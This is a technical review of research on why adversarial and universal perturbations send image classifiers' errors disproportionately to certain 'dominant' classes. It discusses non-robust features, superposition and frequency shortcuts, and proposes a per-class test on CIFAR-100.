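Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show birds, and a linear feature equals +1 for every bird and −1 for every other picture. The feature has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a usefulness of 1. Its slope is the amount it changes when a picture moves one unit in the direction that changes the feature most. The table compares two such features under perturbations of length 0.3.

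| | Slope 4 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change the perturbation can cause | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Robust usefulness | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Perturbation that brings a non-bird to zero | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both features identify birds equally well in ordinary pictures, but only the steeper one is non-robust. If a classifier relied on the steeper feature alone and placed the boundary at zero, a perturbation slightly larger than 0.25 would make it label any non-bird picture a bird. With the shallower feature, the perturbation would have to be twice as large.

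A perturbation of the same length would also move an image of a bird out of the bird class. Under individual attacks, a class with a steep feature should therefore lose many images as well as gain many. A universal perturbation that adds the bird pattern to every image differs because images of birds keep their label.

Non-robust features could explain dominance only if one class's features differed from those of the others. The definitions don't determine which class receives the errors. If each of ten classes had an equally steep feature, and the network relied equally on all ten, no class would have an advantage. Neither class is favoured in the two-class model that Ilyas and colleagues solve, where the inputs of both classes have the same spread and opposite averages. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) adapts the definition to several classes. It calls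 a class's feature nonrobust if, after a small perturbation, the feature is correlated with another class instead, but it doesn't specify which one.

A class can also dominate without having a less robust feature than its rivals, because its score's sensitivity depends on both the feature's slope and the weight the classifier gives that feature. In the symmetric three-class linear model, class 1's score, treated as a feature and scaled, has a usefulness of 0.94 and a slope of 1.41. Doubling w_1 doubles the score, but the scaling removes the factor of two, so both numbers stay the same. Yet with w_1 doubled and perturbations limited to length 0.9, class 1 is the only class that can absorb both of the other inputs. In Ilyas and colleagues' framework, doubling w_1 changes the weight the classifier gives the feature.

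### Training on relabelled pictures

To find out whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict real classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures with apparently wrong labels:

1. They gave each picture a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule. A fixed rule might, for example, relabel every cat as a dog.
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the new label to the picture.
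3. They trained a new network on the perturbed pictures and their new labels.
4. They tested this network on ordinary pictures with the correct labels.

The table gives the accuracies on the ordinary test pictures. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
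| Perturbed pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is especially informative, because a network that learned only the visible content would call cats "dog" and get almost every test picture wrong. A perturbation towards "dog" must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a loophole that Goh identified in their definition of a useful non-robust feature. One can add a robust feature, such as the presence of a beak, to a fragile pattern unrelated to the label. The sum predicts the label because of the beak, and a small perturbation can reverse it because of the pattern, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues reply that perturbations of a meaningless pattern couldn't have taught a new network to classify ordinary pictures.

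Another experiment removed non-robust features from the training set. Each new picture began as a randomly chosen one, and its pixels were changed until an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same last-layer features for it as for a given training picture. It was then given that training picture's label. An ordinary network trained on the resulting set did well on both clean and attacked test pictures. When the new pictures were made by matching an ordinary network's features instead, training on them still gave good accuracy on clean pictures but almost no resistance to attacks.

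The main paper reports overall accuracy, not accuracy for each class. The 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 could mean that all ten classes have moderately strong non-robust features, or that six have very strong ones and four have almost none. Only the second case would give some classes an advantage that might make them dominant.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images with perturbations made for a ResNet-50, relabelled by a fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Designs therefore seem to differ in how much they rely on the same non-robust features. This could help explain why the dominant class varies between ImageNet networks, though nobody appears to have compared the features with the dominant classes.

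### How much universal perturbations teach

Universal perturbations produce the clearest cases of dominance, but Ilyas and colleagues used a separate perturbation for each picture. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* repeats the experiment with random new labels, using universal perturbations aimed at each class. The main dataset had ten broad classes, such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus", each combining six ImageNet classes. Since a universal perturbation works on only some pictures, the researchers kept only the pictures it moved to the target class and reduced the comparison set to match.

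| Data and limit on the perturbation | Accuracy after training on individual perturbations | Accuracy after training on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, vector length 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet classes, pixel change 8 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vector length 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

With ten classes, random guessing would again be right 10% of the time. The networks learned something about the real classes from universal perturbations, but much less than from individual ones.

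Accuracy fell even when only a few pictures shared a perturbation, from 74.5% with one picture per perturbation to 57.1% with two, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Making one perturbation work on several pictures must change what it contains, because the drop with two pictures can't be explained by their sharing the permitted length. Individual perturbations of half that length still gave 76.6%.

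Small changes to robust features could account for some of the remaining accuracy. To test this, the researchers relabelled the images by a fixed rule that makes robust features misleading, and accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. This is still well above chance, so universal perturbations contain some non-robust features. In another test, as they strengthened a "bird" perturbation, an ordinary network classified more images as birds, but an adversarially trained network did not.

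A new network learns most from perturbations made for single images, which seem to send most images to their own runner-up classes. This casts doubt on the idea that dominant classes are simply those with the strongest non-robust features, since one would then expect the perturbations that produce dominance to be rich in such features.

However, a pattern can cause many images to be misclassified even if a network learns little from it. Accuracy after relabelling depends on how well the patterns for all ten classes cover the variety of real pictures, whereas a class can dominate with just one pattern that raises its score on most images. When magnified, the universal perturbations contained recognisable parts of their target class, such as a bird's head, and these parts were the most effective when the researchers tested small patches separately. A faint bird's head might cause thousands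 of photographs to be classified as "bird" but do little to help a new network recognise birds seen from behind or in flight. The researchers considered whether reusing the same few perturbations had limited what the network could learn, but adding more improved accuracy only slightly.

This leaves room for the narrower hypothesis that a dominant class has at least one non-robust feature that works on nearly every image, even if its features are no more predictive overall than those of other classes. Class-identity directions, which networks use in both correct and incorrect classifications, would fit this description.

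The position of the pattern seems to matter little for universal perturbations, which kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them across the image. The effect of individual perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. Repeated searches for the same target also produced patterns that looked alike. The researchers therefore question whether the nearly perpendicular perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for GoogLeNet differed in content or were similar patterns in different places.

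In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the search for a universal perturbation occasionally failed for "bird" and "cat". Other CIFAR-10 networks favoured these two classes under noise and individual attacks. If strong non-robust features caused those preferences, the search might be expected to fail least often for these classes. This is only a hint, because the paper mentions a few failed searches without giving success rates for each class, and the studies used different networks.

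### Disputes about non-robust features

Adversarial examples don't have to use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks. Training on them with their new labels didn't produce a good classifier, so the perturbations apparently contained nothing that predicts real classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that don't directly use non-robust features.

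Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but reply that a network will remain vulnerable as long as it relies on useful non-robust features, whatever other weaknesses it has. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, in which an adversarial example fools a second network because both networks have learned the same non-robust features.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* found that, for all ten target classes, universal perturbations moved images into the target class on a second network less often than individual perturbations did, even when the two networks differed only in their random initialization. Zhang and colleagues' "sea lion" perturbation also transferred poorly to most other designs. If shared features explain transfer, a universal perturbation may depend partly on peculiarities of one trained network. The strength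 of a class's non-robust features in the data would then only partly predict whether the class dominates.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) treats robust and non-robust features as entangled. It proposes that robust features are more universal, meaning different networks are more likely to share them. In its experiments, adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network transferred to ordinary networks better than those made for an ordinary network. A similar asymmetry appears in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, where a universal perturbation made for an adversarially trained network also fooled an ordinary one, even after the researchers scaled it down.

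If networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones, a class may dominate across many networks because of its robust features. Visible objects can also attract images to a class, as bird feeders do for "hummingbird", and a small perturbation can't remove a bird feeder. Researchers would therefore need to measure robust features as well, or they might attribute an effect of both kinds of feature to the non-robust ones alone.

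*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful. Ilyas and colleagues obtained these features from networks trained on labelled images and tested them on networks trained the same way, but networks can also learn from unlabelled images, for example by filling in missing parts. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the objection as saying that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only networks trained on labels. It also cites 2021 research in which only some non-robust features drove adversarial predictions.

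The objection is weak for dominant classes, because researchers have observed them in networks trained on labels. A shortcut that only these networks use could still make one class easy to reach. The finding about subsets is a bigger problem, because if only a few of a class's non-robust features affect attacks, adding up the usefulness of all of them could rank the classes wrongly.

Non-robust features may also matter for unperturbed images. *Natural Jammers* identifies ordinary test images that adversarially trained networks classify more accurately than standard networks do, and attributes the difference to misleading non-robust features. Counting how often standard networks assign each wrong label to these images would show whether the errors are concentrated in particular classes.

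### Superposition

A more recent explanation of adversarial examples is based on how a network stores features. A layer with 20 values allows only 20 directions at right angles to one another. To represent 100 features, it has to use directions that overlap, which is called superposition. Increasing one feature then slightly changes the measured values of features whose directions overlap with it, which is called interference. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features together so that their small effects on a chosen feature add up.

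Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that encode 100 artificial features in 20 hidden values. They varied how rarely each feature was active, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks harder to attack and also reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this reduction to non-robust features. In its artificial task, adversarially trained networks drop these features, which interfere more with other features than the retained ones do.

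For ResNet18, an ImageNet network, the evidence is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. An average clean image activated 126 of these features in the last stage. A PGD attack raised the average to 351, as one would expect if the attack exploited interference, but the one-step fast gradient sign attack raised it only to 128. They note that they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't tell how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

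Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, come closer to making predictions about classes. They placed a narrow layer before the class scores of image classifiers, which forced the classes' weight vectors to overlap. They used only these vectors to predict how an attack that moves a picture from class s to class t would affect every other class's score. The predicted effect on class c is w_c·(w_t − w_s). For example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score.

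On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two values and 0.16 when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues excluded the starting class s and the target class t from the calculation because the attack determines how their scores change. The method therefore predicts how an attack between two known classes affects the scores of the other classes, but not which class the picture will reach.

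Widening the layer did little to protect the networks. They correctly classified 11.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with two values in the layer and 13.8% with ten. In the artificial task, however, all 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed when the layer had as many values as there were classes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. Most of the image networks' vulnerability must have come from something other than superposition in the last layer.

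The same geometry could in principle predict which class an attacked input ends up in. In one of Stevinson and colleagues' examples, the weight vectors for classes 1 and 2 are at right angles, the vector for class 3 is halfway between them, and all three have length 1. Suppose there are no offsets and one input lies at the tip of each vector. The class 1 input is then 0.38 from class 3's region and 0.92 from class 2's. The class 2 input is likewise closer to class 3's region than to class 1's. Attacks on individual inputs would therefore send both to class 3, even though its region covers only 12.5% of all directions.

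In this example, a single perturbation needs a length of 1.00 to send both other inputs into class 3, compared with 0.92 for class 1 or class 2. A perturbation slightly longer than 0.41 can change two labels, but it sends the two inputs into different classes. A crowded arrangement can therefore make one class the most common result of individual attacks even though a universal perturbation can reach another class more easily.

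In the trained image networks, similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" had overlapping weight vectors. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of these vectors probably follows the confusion matrix, so that classes the network often confuses lie close together. This would help predict attractor classes, but a class close to a few similar classes isn't necessarily close to all the others.

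The arrangement of the class vectors was also similar in networks trained from different random starts, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. If dominance depended on this arrangement, retraining a network should usually leave the dominant class unchanged. But when Stevinson and colleagues started with a network pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, the class vectors were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random. Strong pretraining might therefore remove any advantage the geometry gives a class.

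Some ImageNet classifiers have too few dimensions for such an even arrangement. Perfect symmetry among 1,000 classes requires 999 dimensions, and ResNet-18 has only 512 last-layer features. But a class can dominate even when the network has enough dimensions. ResNet50 has 2,048 last-layer features, and a single universal perturbation made it classify 51% of images as "bubble". Its class vectors could still be crowded, because networks may use fewer dimensions than they have, as Stevinson and colleagues found when they increased the penalty on large weights.

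### Frequency shortcuts

Researchers can also compare classes by the level of detail at which a network recognises them. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form fine textures and edges. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a network to identify a class. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) proposes a measure of each class's frequency characteristics and a method for finding such shortcuts. It reports that the shortcuts can involve texture or shape, that they carry over to other test sets, and that larger networks and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) don't fully prevent them.

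A class with a frequency shortcut could absorb images whenever a disturbance adds the frequencies that the shortcut relies on. This might explain why ResNet-152 favoured different classes under uniform noise and phase noise, which alter an image's frequency components differently. One could test this by adding the frequencies from each class's shortcut to images of other classes and counting how many change label.

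A frequency shortcut isn't always a non-robust feature. If it consists of broad shapes with strong contrast, a small perturbation may be too weak to reproduce it. The frequency measure could still help distinguish between explanations, because it doesn't require an attack to find which patterns identify a class.

### A test for each class

To settle whether non-robust features explain dominance, researchers would have to measure these features in each class and then predict the errors of networks not used in the measurement. CIFAR-100 seems a practical choice because it has 100 equally common classes. With that many classes, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.2, compared with about 0.65 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. ImageNet has more classes, but *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* left the full dataset out of its relabelling experiments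 because it would have required too much computation.

The test could work as follows:

1. Train 20 networks of the same design from different random starts, and set ten aside.
2. Use the other ten to perturb pictures towards randomly chosen classes, with the same perturbation length and the same number of pictures for each class.
3. Train new networks on these pictures, labelled with their target classes.
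4. For each class, measure how often a new network gives a random ordinary picture of that class a higher score for it than a random ordinary picture of another class. Guessing would give 50%.
5. On the ten networks from step 2, measure each class's sensitivity, how far its score usually trails the winning score, and how much random noise the networks assign to it.
6. Use these measurements to predict each class's share of the errors.
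7. Run several untargeted universal attacks on the ten networks set aside, and compare the results with the predictions.

The comparison in step 4 is better than plain accuracy, because a network that called every picture "bird" would have perfect accuracy on birds but score only 50% here. It is also easier to interpret than usefulness as Ilyas and colleagues define it, because their measure depends on how common a class is. A feature that identifies a class perfectly has a usefulness of 1 if the class makes up half the data, but only 0.6 if it makes up a tenth and 0.2 if it makes up a hundredth.

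Measuring the features on ordinary pictures also avoids much of the circularity in the speech study's evidence for the sensitivity hypothesis. Some robust features will leak into the perturbed pictures, so the researchers should repeat steps 2 to 4 using several different fixed rules for changing the labels. A single rule could favour some classes by pairing them with others they resemble.

| Result on the networks set aside | What it would suggest |
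|---|---|
| Classes with stronger non-robust features receive more errors, even among classes whose scores trail by similar amounts | Non-robust features contribute to dominance |
| Sensitivity predicts the errors, but the strength of non-robust features doesn't | The network overreacts to some patterns, whether or not they predict the label well |
| Classes whose scores trail by less receive more errors, even when sensitivity is similar | Dominant classes are close to most images from the start |
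| The classes that receive most noise also receive most errors | Region size may matter after all |
| The dominant class changes from one random start to the next | Chance in training decides which class dominates |

Testing whether dominant classes have stronger non-robust features requires several attacks, because a network's dominant class can change with the attack. If the ranking of classes varied as much between attacks as between networks, even a perfect measure of non-robust features could do little to predict which class dominates.

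A successful prediction still wouldn't prove that the features cause the errors. Researchers could test this by weakening the non-robust features of one dominant class, with the method Ilyas and colleagues used to remove them from a whole training set. They would rebuild that class's pictures to match the features of an adversarially trained network, and all other pictures to match those of an ordinary network. In a second training set, every class would match the ordinary network. If the class dominated only in networks trained on the second set, its non-robust features would be the likely cause. Rebuilding one class differently might give its pictures a recognisable texture, so the researchers should repeat the procedure with a class that had never been dominant.
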